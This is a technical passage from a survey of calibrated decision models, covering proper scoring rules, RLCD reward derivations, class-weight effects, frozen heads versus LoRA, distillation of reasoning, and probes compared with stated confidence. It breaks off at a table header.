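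A program with threshold $c$ acts whenever $p > c$, gaining $1-c$ if the event happens and losing $c$ if it doesn't. The integral adds up these gains and losses over all thresholds, weighted by $w(c)$. The slope of the expected score is $w(p)(q-p)$, so the expected score is highest at $p = q$ for any positive weight. A constant weight of 2 gives the Brier score, apart from its sign and a constant, and a weight of $1/(c(1-c))$ gives the same slope as the log score. Zhuang and colleagues use a weight that is an equal mixture of a uniform density and one that peaks near 0.9, so a small error at 0.9 counts about three and a half times as much as the same error at 0.5.

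### Reliability, resolution and uncertainty

A lower Brier score can come from better calibration or from better separation of right and wrong answers. With forecasts grouped into bins, the score splits into three terms:

$$\text{Brier} = \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}(\text{conf}_m - \text{acc}_m)^2}_{\text{reliability}} - \underbrace{\sum_m \frac{n_m}{n}(\text{acc}_m - \bar y)^2}_{\text{resolution}} + \underbrace{\bar y(1-\bar y)}_{\text{uncertainty}}$$

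Here $\bar y$ is the overall share of right answers, and the formula is exact when all forecasts within a bin are equal. Reliability uses the squares of the gaps in ECE, and lower is better. Resolution measures how far the accuracy in each bin is from $\bar y$, and higher is better. Uncertainty depends only on the data.

The forty answers that gave an ECE of 0.075 (six of ten right at 0.9, eighteen of thirty at 0.6) have a reliability of 0.0225 and an uncertainty of 0.24. Resolution is zero because both groups were right 60% of the time. The higher confidence therefore carried no information, which the low ECE doesn't show. The Brier score is 0.2625, worse than the 0.24 from reporting 0.6 every time.

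A head can also have good resolution but poor reliability. In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) fitted a logistic head with 2,305 parameters to the last hidden state of a frozen Gemma 2 model with 2 billion weights, to predict whether the model's answer to a question is right. The head's resolution was 0.064, the best of the eight methods they compared, but its reliability error of 0.07 offset this, so its Brier score of 0.16 was no better than that of a constant forecast at the base rate. A two-parameter rescaling of the log-odds then cut the reliability error to 0.0001 and the Brier score to 0.09. This kind of rescaling keeps the order of the answers, so it could not have helped a method with little resolution. The head's poor reliability came largely from its loss, which was not a proper scoring rule.

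### What is known about RLCD

TypeSafe trains Jev with a method it calls reinforcement learning for calibrated decisions (RLCD). In reinforcement learning, a model tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Almeida says the two usual versions for chat models reward answers that people prefer or that a program can verify, whereas RLCD aims for honest probabilities. *Hidden Risks of Jev* (2026) reports that the company does not disclose the format of the training examples, the reward or the loss. *Typed Decision Models* (2026), an early audit of the field, also lists the reward as not public. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (2026) credits the open project OpenJev-RLCD with reproducing Jev's three-stage training, but outsiders cannot confirm this because the recipe has not been published.

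The open versions at least show how such a method can work. The simplest is Eve-RLCD, which *Hidden Risks of Jev* describes. It starts from Qwen3-0.6B-Base and trains on labelled decisions with cross-entropy. A second stage then samples one option $a$ from the model's own probabilities $p$ and learns only whether that option was right, $c_a = 1$ or $c_a = 0$. The reward is

$$r_a = c_a - p_a.$$

REINFORCE, a standard algorithm for learning from sampled actions, changes the weights in the direction $r_a \nabla \log p_a$. Antunes and colleagues show where the average step leads. The model draws option $k$ with probability $p_k$, and $\nabla \log p_k$ equals $\nabla p_k / p_k$, so the two factors of $p_k$ cancel. The average contribution of option $k$ is

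$$p_k \cdot (c_k - p_k) \cdot \frac{\nabla p_k}{p_k} = (c_k - p_k)\,\nabla p_k = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,\nabla\,(c_k - p_k)^2,$$

where the last step is the chain rule. Adding up the options gives the whole Brier score on the right. On average, then, this reinforcement learning takes half a step down the Brier score.

Suppose a ticket needs escalating and the model gives P(yes) = 0.6. Sampling "yes" earns a reward of 0.4, which makes "yes" more likely, and sampling "no" earns −0.4, which makes "no" less likely, so both raise P(yes). Over many similar tickets, 70% of which need escalating, the average reward is $0.7 - p$ for "yes" and $p - 0.7$ for "no", where $p$ is P(yes). Both are zero at $p = 0.7$, so $p$ stops changing on average. If the reward were $c_a$ alone, as in ordinary training on verifiable answers, training would on average keep pushing $p$ towards 1, because the expected reward would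 be the linear one from before. *SanSi* (2026), which describes another open decision model, gives the same reason for subtracting the stated probability.

The derivation depends on treating $r_a$ as a fixed number when computing the step. The reward is not a proper score, and differentiating through the $p_a$ inside it would maximise $\sum_a p_a(q_a - p_a)$, where $q_a$ is the true probability of option $a$. For a yes/no event with $q = 0.7$, that expression peaks at $p = 0.6$, so the model would end up underconfident.

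Other open projects use the name RLCD for different procedures. Laya, a decision model built on a bidirectional encoder, adds random noise to the logits and scores the resulting distribution with a strictly proper rule. Antunes and colleagues point out that on average this follows the gradient of the score smoothed by the noise. *Chinese Decision* (2026) also perturbs the logits, four times per question. Its reward is the sum of the log score, the spherical score (the right option's probability divided by the Euclidean length of the probability vector) and, for ordered answers, the ranked probability score. Training combines this reward with ordinary cross-entropy. The 2B and 4B models have no version trained on cross-entropy alone, so RLCD's contribution to them is unknown. *Qwen-Audio-Jev* (2026) trains a model to make decisions about audio, using sampled rewards built from the Brier and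 ranked probability scores.

### When sampling is necessary

If the correct option is known for every training ticket, the engineer can compute the Brier gradient directly, and sampling only adds noise. Suppose a ticket needs escalating but the model gives "yes" a probability of just 0.01. For the same half Brier score, the exact step on the logit is about 0.02. With sampling, the step is about 0.01 in 99 draws out of 100 and 0.98 in the other. The average is the same, but training depends on the rare draw to reach it.

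Sampling becomes necessary when only the outcome of the chosen action is visible. If the system sends a ticket to the payments team and payments sends it back, the log shows that "payments" was wrong but not which of the other two teams was right. Statisticians call this bandit feedback. With only two possible answers, a wrong "yes" means the answer was "no", so the problem disappears unless acting hides the outcome. For example, if a person steps in at once, the log may never show what would have happened if they had waited.

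Even then the engineer does not need REINFORCE. *Learning a calibrated decision head from logged bandit feedback* (2026) also tests a loss that takes the squared error $(c_a - p_a)^2$ on the sampled option alone and differentiates it directly. Each term is a Brier loss for the question "is option $a$ right?", so it is lowest when $p_a$ is the true probability. On SST-5, a set of film-review sentences labelled with five levels of sentiment, the direct loss reached an accuracy of 0.622, and the two REINFORCE versions reached 0.623 and 0.624. When the training data had full labels, none of the study's four bandit losses had a lower average ECE on unseen kinds of question than ordinary supervised training plus one fitted temperature.

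Zhuang and colleagues compared sampled and exact gradients of a new objective on a 4B model that answers in a single pass. Calibration error was 5.1 points with cross-entropy, 3.9 with the new objective and exact gradients, and 5.3 with the new objective and sampled gradients, while scores on their main benchmark hardly differed. The objective combines the log score with terms for useful answers and is not guaranteed to be strictly proper, so the experiment is better evidence about sampling noise than about proper scoring.

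*SanSi*, by contrast, reports lower ECE with reinforcement learning than with the supervised loss. Over three training runs with different random seeds, ECE was 0.093, 0.071 and 0.064 with reinforcement learning and 0.099, 0.100 and 0.079 with the supervised loss, at about the same accuracy. The reward follows the Brier gradient times $(G-1)/2G$, where $G$ is the number of answers sampled per question, and that gradient could have been computed from the labels without sampling. The gain may therefore come from the change of loss or from sampling noise, which can reduce overfitting, but three runs are too few to tell.

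### Rewarding the reasoning before a decision

Sampling is also hard to avoid when the model writes text before it decides, because the text is made of discrete tokens and the loss has no derivative with respect to them. Zhuang and colleagues' AutoThink models first compute the probabilities of the option letters in one pass, giving $p_0$. If the highest probability is below 0.9, the model writes out its reasoning and computes the probabilities again, giving $p_1$. The final answer is then the weighted average $0.25p_0 + 0.75p_1$.

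Their method, RLCD², trains the reasoning with the reward

$$r = S(p_1, t) - S(p_0, t) - \lambda\max(0, |\tau| - B),$$

where $S$ is their threshold-weighted score, $t$ the correct answer and $|\tau|$ the length of the reasoning in tokens. The last term charges $\lambda = 0.0001$ for each token beyond a budget $B$ of 3,072, so a trace that runs to the limit of 4,096 tokens loses about 0.1. Reasoning earns a reward only if it improves the probabilities, and a model that was already right can still gain by becoming more certain. A frozen copy of the model computes both sets of probabilities during training. The model that writes the reasoning is not frozen, and all its language-model weights change.

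RLCD² mainly shortened the reasoning. The share of traces that the 9B model finished within the limit rose from 45.9% to 93.9%, and the average length fell from 2,494 tokens to 868. Accuracy on held-out questions stayed near 80.4%. Calibration barely changed. The 4B model's calibration error after reasoning fell from 9.0 to 8.1 points, but with temperatures applied it went from 3.1 to 3.2. A tighter budget of 512 tokens hurt the 4B model's accuracy on pairs of computational problems that differ in one decisive detail. The share of pairs in which it got both problems right fell from 60.4% to 52.9%.

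### Class weights and other ways to lose properness

Many training scripts multiply the loss on one class by a weight $w$ so that a common class does not swamp a rare one. With a weight on the "yes" cases, the expected log loss becomes $-wq\ln p - (1-q)\ln(1-p)$. Setting its slope to zero gives

$$p = \frac{wq}{wq + 1 - q}.$$

If $q = 0.8$ and $w = 0.25$, the head's best report is $0.2/(0.2 + 0.2) = 0.5$, even though the event happens 80% of the time.

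Alves and Vermeersch trained their head with a weighted loss. Right answers outnumbered wrong ones by three to one in their training data, so they gave right answers a weight of about a third. A head that minimises this loss returns 0.5 for answers that are right 75% of the time. The measured expected calibration error (ECE) was 0.22, with scores well below the actual success rates. Grading also contributed to this gap. Each training question had one reference answer, while a validation question could have several, so grading was stricter in training. Grading the validation answers against a single reference cut the reliability error by about half, to 0.03.

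In log-odds, the formula is $\ln\frac{p}{1-p} = \ln\frac{q}{1-q} + \ln w$. A class weight shifts every ideal logit by the same amount, so the ranking doesn't change and subtracting $\ln w$ undoes the shift. This is why Alves and Vermeersch's rescaling could reduce the ECE to 0.006. The weight does little harm, and may be what the engineer wants, if the classifier only has to choose between two classes, but it is a mistake if a program uses the output as a probability.

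Focal loss has a similar effect. It multiplies the log loss by $(1-p_y)^\gamma$, where $p_y$ is the probability of the right answer, so easy examples count less. With $\gamma = 2$ and a true probability of $q = 0.7$, the expected loss is lowest at a predicted probability near $p = 0.58$.

### Comparing losses on a frozen backbone

Geuter and colleagues tested whether the choice of loss matters in practice. They computed the hidden states of a frozen Qwen3.5-4B once and trained linear heads on them, starting from the output rows for the answer letters. The table shows average accuracy on seven public decision datasets not used in training, and ECE averaged over six of them, before and after fitting one temperature. For loss families with several settings, it shows one setting.

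| Loss for the head | Accuracy (%) | ECE | ECE with temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training (letter readout) | 76.8 | 0.109 | 0.096 |
| Cross-entropy | 78.5 | 0.092 | 0.092 |
| Brier score | 79.6 | 0.093 | 0.094 |
| Focal loss, $\gamma = 2$ | 76.3 | 0.193 | 0.099 |
| Cross-entropy plus a smooth version of ECE | 78.5 | 0.089 | 0.090 |
| Cross-entropy plus a kernel measure of calibration | 78.8 | 0.086 | 0.086 |
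| Cross-entropy on an even mix of label and letter readout | 78.4 | 0.083 | 0.082 |
| Expected utility plus cross-entropy | 79.4 | 0.076 | 0.094 |

No loss clearly improved calibration over cross-entropy after each head was scaled by its own temperature. The largest improvement in ECE was about 0.01, from a single run. Focal loss differs noticeably from the other losses only before temperature scaling. Its optimum is underconfident everywhere, and because the error always has the same direction, a single temperature can largely correct it.

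The method in the last row is the closest the team came to RLCD. The head gets an extra output for abstaining. A right answer scores 1, a wrong one scores −3, and abstaining scores 0, so answering has a higher expected score than abstaining only when the top option is more than 75% likely. This reward is linear in the probabilities and would drive them to 0 or 1 if used alone, so the team averaged it with cross-entropy. The mixture had the lowest raw ECE and gained 0.9 ± 0.9 points of accuracy, but its calibration advantage disappeared after temperature scaling. When the team trained LoRA adapters on Gemma 4 31B with the same mixture, the result was within the range of their ordinary runs.

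In these experiments, ECE stayed at about 0.09 under every loss, including two that penalise miscalibration directly. A special calibration loss is therefore unlikely to fix the miscalibration of a head trained on a frozen model. The experiments cover one small backbone and mostly one run per loss, so they cannot rule out small differences between losses.

### Why a proper loss does not guarantee calibration

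Properness is a property of the expected loss, but training minimises the average loss over a finite set of tickets. With hidden states of 5,120 numbers, a linear head can usually fit any set of labels on up to 5,121 tickets perfectly. The log loss then keeps falling towards zero as the weights grow, and every probability moves towards 0 or 1. These extreme probabilities are all correct on the training tickets, but some are wrong on new tickets, so the head is overconfident. Engineers limit this by penalising large weights or stopping training early. Alves and Vermeersch trained for 30 passes over the data and kept the weights from the tenth, when the loss on held-out answers was lowest.

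Geuter and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained LoRA adapters on Gemma 4 31B with cross-entropy. Their accuracy measure kept rising until step 2,400, but their calibration score peaked at step 1,500. It had fallen from 94.2 to 91.8 by step 3,000, even though they fitted new temperatures at every checkpoint. More data does not remove the problem either. Zhuang and colleagues retrained all the language-model weights with cross-entropy, using about 2.7 million decisions for most of their models, and every temperature they fitted afterwards was above one, which indicates overconfidence.

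A linear head may also be unable to represent the true probabilities. Training with the log loss makes the head's average probability match the share of "yes" labels in the training set, because the constant $b$ minimizes the loss only when the two are equal. They may still differ within a group of tickets. For example, the head can give probabilities that are too high for refunds and too low for failed payments, with the errors cancelling in the overall average.

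The expected loss is an average over the population that supplied the training data. A head that reports the true frequencies there can be wrong on other data, where outcomes have a different frequency given the same hidden states. Antunes and colleagues trained an encoder entirely with sums of strictly proper losses, without freezing its main layers. They tested it on synthetic material held out of training, much of it about routing letters through fictitious organisations the model had never seen. On choice questions, its average confidence was 0.865, its accuracy was 0.678 and its ECE was 0.188. On yes/no questions from the same material, which were nearly all easy to separate, its ECE was 0.012.

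## What a head can do while the backbone stays frozen

Changing the loss changed the accuracy of a head on the frozen Qwen3.5-4B by only about three points, and the best result was 79.6%. When Geuter and colleagues trained LoRA adapters along with the head, using the same pool of training questions, accuracy on the same seven datasets reached 85.4%. On the larger Qwen3.6-27B, no head they trained on the frozen model beat the untrained letter readout, which got 88.3%. For a model that has to answer any question, the choice of weights to train seems to matter more than the choice of loss.

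### Four set-ups

An engineer can use the letter readout as it is, train a head on a strictly frozen backbone, train LoRA adapters with or without a head, or fine-tune the whole backbone. The number of trained weights varies widely between these options. In *Large Decision Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained 106,000 weights in a head and about 40 million in LoRA adapters on Qwen3.5-9B, which has about 9 billion weights.

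With a strictly frozen backbone, one copy of the model can keep generating text and serve many heads at once. LoRA training or full fine-tuning changes the hidden states, so heads fitted to the old ones may no longer work.

### Head-only training against LoRA

Geuter and colleagues compared most of these set-ups on Gemma 4 31B, using OpenDecisions, their set of 2,352 test questions. Their score, Capability, is the average of an accuracy score $I$ and a calibration score $C$:

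$$\text{Capability} = \frac{I + C}{2}, \qquad I = 100\,\frac{\text{accuracy} - \text{chance}}{1 - \text{chance}}.$$

An accuracy of 85% on four-option questions gives $I = 80$. Each question type and difficulty level has its own $I$, and the hardest level counts four times as much as the easiest. For choice and yes/no questions, the calibration score $C$ is $100(1 - \text{ECE}/0.5)$, so an ECE of 0.05 gives 90. For score questions, $C$ is the average of this and $100(1 - \text{RPS})$, where RPS is the ranked probability score. A system with $I = 80$ and $C = 90$ has a Capability of 85.

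Calibration makes up half of the Capability score, so a system can raise its score without getting more answers right. Fitting temperatures alone raised Gemma's letter readout from 72.9 to 79.6, so a trained head has to beat 79.6.

| What training changes | Capability | Difference from LoRA and head |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing (letter readout with fitted temperatures) | 79.6 | −4.8 ± 2.0 |
| Head only | 78.9 | −5.5 ± 2.5 |
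| LoRA, with the head left at its starting weights | 84.9 | +0.6 ± 2.1 |
| LoRA and head | 84.4 | – |
| LoRA and head, on the pretrained-only Gemma 4 31B | 70.3 | −14.1 ± 3.3 |

The 84.4 is the mean of three training runs, while the other trained variants had one run each. Training the head alone gained nothing over the letter readout. LoRA gained about five points with the head unchanged. These runs used the team's first recipe, with 400 training steps. New data and longer training later brought the same backbone to 89.0, but the team did not repeat this part of the ablation.

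Chen and colleagues found the same pattern on Qwen3.5-9B. Using the same data, they trained the output rows for 26 option letters and, separately, LoRA adapters. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Test questions | Untrained | Head only | LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eight human-labelled sources used during development | 66.1 | 66.2 | 71.6 |
| Business workflows labelled by a language model | 63.5 | 64.9 | 72.2 |
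| New kinds of decision, written and labelled by models | 52.5 | 52.2 | 66.1 |
| Eight other human-labelled sources | 69.4 | 69.5 | 75.0 |

The comparison favoured the head, because its training settings were chosen from 120 candidates while LoRA got one fixed recipe. On the first set, the head cut ECE from 0.171 to 0.043, but fitting a temperature to the untrained readout cut it nearly as much, to 0.065. In preliminary experiments on the same kind of readout, *General Decision Models* (Duan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) also found that training only the label rows barely changed accuracy.

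The 70.3 in Geuter and colleagues' ablation is harder to interpret. It comes from a base model, which had not been trained to follow instructions, and their prompt used chat markers the model had never seen. Before decision training, the model scored 37.2 with that prompt and 64.0 with a plain one, so some of the training probably went into learning the format. The gap between base and instruction-tuned versions may also depend on the model family. With the plain prompt and no decision training, the instruction-tuned version was 14.9 points ahead for Gemma 4 31B but only 4.1 for Qwen3.5-4B. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* (2026), whose size comparison uses Qwen3 models, found that base, instruction-tuned and reasoning versions of the same model tied after training.

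### Why a new head adds so little

For large models, the last hidden state already contains most of the information needed to answer. Chen and colleagues measured accuracy before and after LoRA training on five sizes of Qwen3.5. Accuracy rose from 50.9% to 66.7% for the smallest model (0.8B weights), but only from 84.3% to 86.6% for the largest (27B). The untrained readout thus had 76% of the trained accuracy at the smallest size and 97% at the largest, although these shares are inflated because guessing also gets some answers right. Training on a sixteenth of the data, about 2,700 records, gave the 9B model 88% of its full gain, which suggests that the adapters mostly adjust abilities the model already has.

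A general head still cannot make this adjustment by itself. Its row for "A" is the same for every prompt, so it can only use signals that mean "option A is right" for any question. Earlier training has already fitted the row to that signal. If the hidden state does not indicate which option fits, a new row cannot recover the answer, but adapters can change the layers that compare the options with the state. The results are consistent with this explanation but don't prove it. Both ablations used linear heads that read one position of the final layer, and a head that reads several layers might find more.

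Once the backbone is also trained, the form of the head hardly matters. *Small Heads, Strong Decisions* compared five readouts on one backbone with the same data, and all scored between 81.3% and 82.0% on familiar tasks. A head with 0.5 million parameters matched one with 27 million and took half the inference time. A 4B backbone scored four points higher than a 0.6B one on familiar tasks and eleven points higher on held-out tasks. *Our Own Jev* (2026) compared trainable and frozen letter rows in otherwise identical models, and the scores differed by 0.41 points at each of two model sizes.

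The number of backbone weights that training changes also matters little in these experiments. Geuter and colleagues got between 84.4 and 84.9 with LoRA ranks from 16 to 128. Duan and colleagues trained one version with LoRA and another that updates the full attention and feed-forward matrices, and the two were within a point of each other at 4B and at 27B.

### One narrow task with few labels

A head on a frozen backbone does much better when it has to answer only one question. In the Bank of England working paper *Improving text classification*, Buckmann and Hill (2025) tested this on 17 tasks with two to four classes each, such as detecting irony in tweets. They put each text into a prompt that ended with the question and ran it through a frozen Llama 2 7B. They then fitted a logistic regression, with a penalty on large weights, to the 4,096 numbers of the final hidden state.

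| Method | Average accuracy |
|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B, untrained readout | 0.62 |
| Head trained on 10 labelled texts | 0.69 |
| Head trained on 30 | 0.75 |
| Head trained on 100 | 0.80 |
| Head trained on 400 | 0.83 |
| GPT-4, answering directly | 0.77 |

In most of the tasks, the head outperformed GPT-4 with at most 60 to 75 labelled texts per class. The GPT-4 results date from late 2023, and a current model would be harder to beat. The head's gain over Llama's own readout does not depend on the comparison with GPT-4, but it would be smaller on a newer backbone with a better readout. With 100 labels, the head raised accuracy from 0.24 to 0.77 on classifying stances towards atheism, but only from 0.89 to 0.90 on film reviews.

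The head can use information in the hidden state that the answer tokens' logits don't capture. Buckmann and Hill fitted a regression on only those logits. It could shift or rescale the model's existing preference, but it did worse than the regression on the full hidden state. A head trained on a single task can also learn from the labels what the annotators counted as "offensive", which the prompt may not explain.

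Surprisingly, a few dozen labels are enough to fit 4,096 weights, even though about two coordinates would perfectly separate two classes of seven examples each by chance. It helps that the hidden states are highly correlated. When the prompt includes the instructions, ten directions account for a median of 63% of their variance, compared with 39% for the bare text. The penalty discourages the head from relying on the many directions in which the texts barely differ.

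Training a head need not require extra labels, because an engineer also needs labels to test a model that has had no training on the task. If a classifier gets 75% of 50 labelled texts right, the 95% confidence interval for its accuracy is 25 points wide. Buckmann and Hill argue that a set of labels large enough to show whether GPT-4 is better is usually large enough to train a head that matches it.

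They measured accuracy rather than calibration. They also balanced the classes in the two-class datasets, so a spam detector trained this way would overestimate the probability of spam in a mailbox where spam is rare.

### Predicting whether the model is right

Another narrow question is whether a model's own answer is correct. Pretraining never fitted the answer letters to this question, but a frozen backbone can be enough to answer it. Alves and Vermeersch's head on Gemma 2 had the best resolution of the methods they compared.

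In *Large Language Models Must Be Taught to Know What They Don't Know* (2024), Kapoor, Gruver and colleagues compared frozen probes with LoRA for predicting correctness. Training on about a thousand graded answers was enough to beat methods without such training, but they concluded that good performance required training through the backbone's features. In the 2026 ablations, LoRA also had an advantage on general decisions, and it was clearer there because a frozen head gained almost nothing. A frozen head is already useful for predicting correctness, so the case for LoRA in that task depends on whether the improvement justifies changing the backbone.

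### Can fine-tuning damage the backbone?

Changing the backbone can make a model less accurate on data unlike its training data. *Fine-Tuning can Distort Pretrained Features and Underperform Out-of-Distribution* (Kumar, Raghunathan and colleagues, 2022) compared full fine-tuning with a linear head on frozen features across ten image recognition datasets. On average, fine-tuning was 2 percentage points more accurate on images like the training data but 7 points less accurate on images from a different distribution. Kumar and colleagues attributed the loss to the head's random initialization. Early in fine-tuning, the features of images like the training data change to fit a head that is still inaccurate, while the features of other images change much less. To reduce this distortion, they trained the head first on frozen features and then fine-tuned the whole model.

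Decision models avoid much of this problem because they start from pretrained letter rows that already work. Geuter and colleagues tested the remedy anyway. A head trained first on frozen features and then jointly with LoRA scored 82.5, and one kept fixed during LoRA training scored 81.6, while the ordinary recipe scored 84.4. Duan and colleagues found that replacing the pretrained rows with a new random head lowered the score by several points, as the older theory predicts.

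LoRA training can help on familiar tasks without helping on new ones. Chen and colleagues trained a 27B model on 20,000 records from 36 public datasets. Accuracy on their human-labelled validation questions rose from 79.3% to 81.8%, but it fell from 89.1% to 88.1% on one set of newly constructed decisions and stayed at 87.5% on another. In a separate study, shrinking the trained update to 65% of its size added 0.3 to 0.8 points for models of 4B and above, so the full update was slightly too large. In these tests, LoRA usually beats the frozen model on new sources, without the large losses that Kumar and colleagues saw on unfamiliar data.

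### Fine-tuned models and their backbones in twelve languages

Šuppa and Kopčan compared each of three open decision models with its own backbone in twelve languages, on intent recognition, inference, reading comprehension, exam questions and topic classification. They call the models "decision heads", but all three were made by fine-tuning the backbone, so the comparison does not show what a head can do on frozen weights. The table gives Brier skill, where higher is better.

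| Decision model | Brier skill | Backbone | Backbone, option letters | Backbone, option texts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pplx-decider | 0.712 | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.584 | 0.410 |
| Clef | 0.674 | Qwen3.8-27B | 0.584 | 0.410 |
| Clef-flash | 0.631 | Qwen3.5-9B | 0.477 | 0.403 |

The fine-tuned models beat their backbones in every language with either readout. They led the option-text readout by 7.6 to 18.2 accuracy points, but much of that lead comes from the weakness of this readout, since the backbones scored higher with the letter readout.

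Accuracy rose more in Hindi, Swahili, Thai and Urdu, which have little text on the web, than in six languages with much more. On new test questions the difference was 4.8 points. The backbones made more mistakes in those four languages, and the fine-tuned models corrected a similar share of mistakes in both groups. If fine-tuning corrects a third of mistakes, a backbone that is wrong 40% of the time gains 13 points and one that is wrong 20% gains 7.

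The instructions and options in the questions stayed in English, which may favour the fine-tuned models. In an exploratory test on the inference questions, translating the instructions and options reduced Clef-flash's lead over its backbone's letter readout by 0.099 in Brier skill. The developers have not disclosed their training data, so Šuppa and Kopčan cannot say how much of the gain comes from training on decisions.

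### Distilling reasoning into a single pass

A backbone may also reach the right answer by writing out its reasoning when its one-pass readout gets the question wrong. On one of Chen and colleagues' sets of new decisions, an untrained 27B model scored 87.5% with the readout and 96.8% with reasoning (using the majority answer from four samples). The gap was largest for calculations with dates and amounts, where the readout was often off by one day or a few dollars. Distillation trains the one-pass readout to reproduce the answers the model reaches after reasoning.

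Duan and colleagues used the same model as teacher and student to build SII-Decision:

1. The model writes two separate chains of reasoning for a question.
2. The program discards the written answers and reads the option probabilities at the end of each chain.
3. The average of the two distributions becomes the target.
4. Training adjusts the model so that its readout without reasoning matches the target.

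If "escalate" gets 0.95 after one chain and 0.65 after the other, the target is their average, 0.80. The loss is cross-entropy plus a term that penalises drift from the original model's readout. The target does not depend on the correct answer, so any question with a fixed list of options can be used for training. The 27B version used 39,279 questions. Training changed the backbone's layers and left the output rows frozen, the reverse of training a head on a frozen backbone.

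SII-Decision-27B scored 79.2% on the choice and yes/no questions of JEVal, the team's benchmark of 36 datasets. Jev scored 78.4%, and SII-Decision-27B's own backbone scored 79.5% when it reasoned and wrote an answer. SII-Decision-27B takes about 0.11 seconds per decision. On newly constructed questions, it beat the untrained readout by about seven points.

The cross-entropy is lowest when the student outputs the teacher's probabilities, whether or not those match the true frequencies. The 27B model had an ECE of 0.015 on JEVal, but the 4B model, which learned from its own weaker reasoning, had 0.084. Intern-Decision-4B, another model of that size, had 0.015.

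Chen and colleagues instead used one teacher, Qwen3.8-27B, for all their students. It generated 16,040 questions and answered each four times with reasoning. The training target was each answer's share of the four votes. They kept only questions where at least three of the four responses matched the intended answer. That left 10,331 questions, which they mixed with labelled data to train LoRA adapters.

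Averaged over three backbones, the full recipe beat ordinary decision training of the same length by 1.8 points on new kinds of decision and by 1.5 on human-labelled sources. Against the version of ordinary training that scored best on validation data, the lead fell to 0.8 points on both, and the interval for new kinds of decision included zero. The recipe also adds more varied labelled questions, so these gains are not due to distillation alone. A cleaner test on the 27B model kept the distilled questions but replaced the reasoned answers with the model's own one-pass answers, which lowered accuracy by 1.2 to 1.9 points on the human-labelled sources and the business workflows.

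Distillation works best when reasoning mainly consists of weighing evidence already in the prompt. SII-Decision-27B recovered most of the benefit of reasoning on intent recognition, harmful requests and emotions, but a quarter or less on GPQA and MMLU-Pro, two sets of difficult exam questions. After distillation, Chen and colleagues' 27B model scored 77.0% in one pass on the human-labelled sources, while its untrained backbone scored 76.0% with reasoning. On the new kinds of decision, many of which require several steps of calculation, the distilled model scored 78.2% and the backbone with reasoning scored 97.8%.

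## Trained readouts compared with stated confidence

Asking a model to write a percentage needs no training and works through any chat interface. A trained readout requires labelled examples and access to hidden states, so it is worth using only if it gives better probabilities.

### P(True) and P(IK)

In 2022, Kadavath and colleagues tested two alternatives to having a model write its confidence as a percentage, using models with up to 52 billion weights. P(True), which needs no extra training, estimates whether one proposed answer is correct. P(IK), short for "I know", comes from a trained head and estimates, before the model answers a question, how often it would answer correctly.

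P(True) depended heavily on the prompt. Without worked examples, it stayed near 50% for typical answers and was poorly calibrated. Adding examples improved its calibration more than its AUROC. On short-answer tasks, showing the model five of its own sampled answers before asking about one of them also helped.

After training on trivia questions alone, the P(IK) head of the largest model had an AUROC of 0.864 and a Brier score of 0.151 on new trivia questions. On arithmetic problems its AUROC was higher, 0.928, but its Brier score was worse, 0.194. Adding arithmetic and two other tasks to the training data lowered the Brier score on arithmetic to 0.042. The trivia-trained head had already ranked the arithmetic problems well, so much of its error was in the scale of its probabilities. On LAMBADA, where the model guesses the last word of a passage, the trivia-trained head had an AUROC of only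 0.606 and a Brier score of 0.431.

The team also considered a written version of P(IK), in which the model learns to answer "With what confidence could you answer this question?" with a percentage from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10. They hoped that examples in the prompt would help this version on new tasks, but early experiments showed no major gain, so they continued with the head alone. The paper therefore doesn't compare the head with a written percentage, although both could have been trained on the same labels.

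### Probes against written probabilities

Sarfati, Tiwari and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say*, made this comparison on forecasts of news events. They used Eternis-Forecaster 8B, a version of Qwen3-8B trained with reinforcement learning to forecast. For each question, the model read retrieved news articles, reasoned in writing, then gave an answer and a probability. They told the model in the prompt that this probability would be scored with the Brier rule. The model answered each of the 302 test questions ten times, producing 3,020 forecasts. Another language model checked the answers against what had happened.

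The probe reads the hidden states at layer 21 of 36, for the prompt and the reasoning, while the forecaster stays frozen. Two trained matrices, $L$ and $R$, each shorten a token's hidden state $x_i$ to 64 numbers. The probe multiplies every number in one list by every number in the other and averages the products over all $N$ tokens:

$$C = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} (L^\top x_i)(R^\top x_i)^\top$$

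A logistic head on the 4,096 entries of $C$ then gives the probability that the forecast is right. $C$ shows which features occur together as well as how strong each one is overall, while a plain average of the hidden states would show only the overall strengths. The probe has about 530,000 trained parameters and was trained with log loss on one labelled forecast for each of about 52,000 training questions.

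The probe's ECE was 0.044, compared with 0.093 for the written probability. The written probabilities were nearly calibrated below 0.5, but forecasts stated at 0.93 came true only 70% of the time, and those stated at 0.75 only 44%. Both methods ranked outcomes about equally well, with an AUROC of about 0.76 each.

The probe's result may be slightly too favorable, because the team trained probes for all 36 layers, three ways of merging tokens and seven stopping points in the reasoning, and justified their choice of probe by its results on the test questions. The advantage persisted on two other sources of questions, with an ECE of 0.064 against 0.089 on sports news and 0.140 against 0.178 on Al Jazeera news. However, training a probe does not guarantee calibration, since the probes that merged tokens with attention ranked the forecasts well but were persistently overconfident.

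Sarfati and colleagues repeated the test on two general-purpose models, GLM-4.7-Flash and GLM-4.5-Air, without changing their weights. They trained the probes on 11,835 labelled forecasts and tested them on 2,960. This time the probes had a lower ECE and a higher AUROC than the models' stated confidence. Some of the ranking advantage could have come from the reasoning text, which sometimes contained a draft answer or probability. In the runs without such drafts, the probes' lead in AUROC was 0.110 for GLM-4.5-Air (95% interval 0.069 to 0.149). For GLM-4.7-Flash it was 0.055, with an interval that includes zero, but only 423 runs were left.

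The gap between trained readouts and stated confidence was widest on factual questions. In *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*, Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave two reasoning models, Qwen3-14B and Ministral-3-8B, 1,000 questions from each of four sets, with ten runs per question. Their probe is a logistic regression on a single hidden state, at the last token before the final answer. They trained it on 10,000 labelled questions from one of the sets, TriviaQA, and none from the other three. Its ECE was 5 to 38 times lower than the stated confidence's, and it had the better AUROC and Brier score on every set with both models. On SimpleQA, where Qwen3-14B got only 6.6% of the questions right, the stated confidence had an ECE of 0.661 and the probe 0.075.

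| Model and task | ECE, written | ECE, probe | AUROC, written | AUROC, probe |
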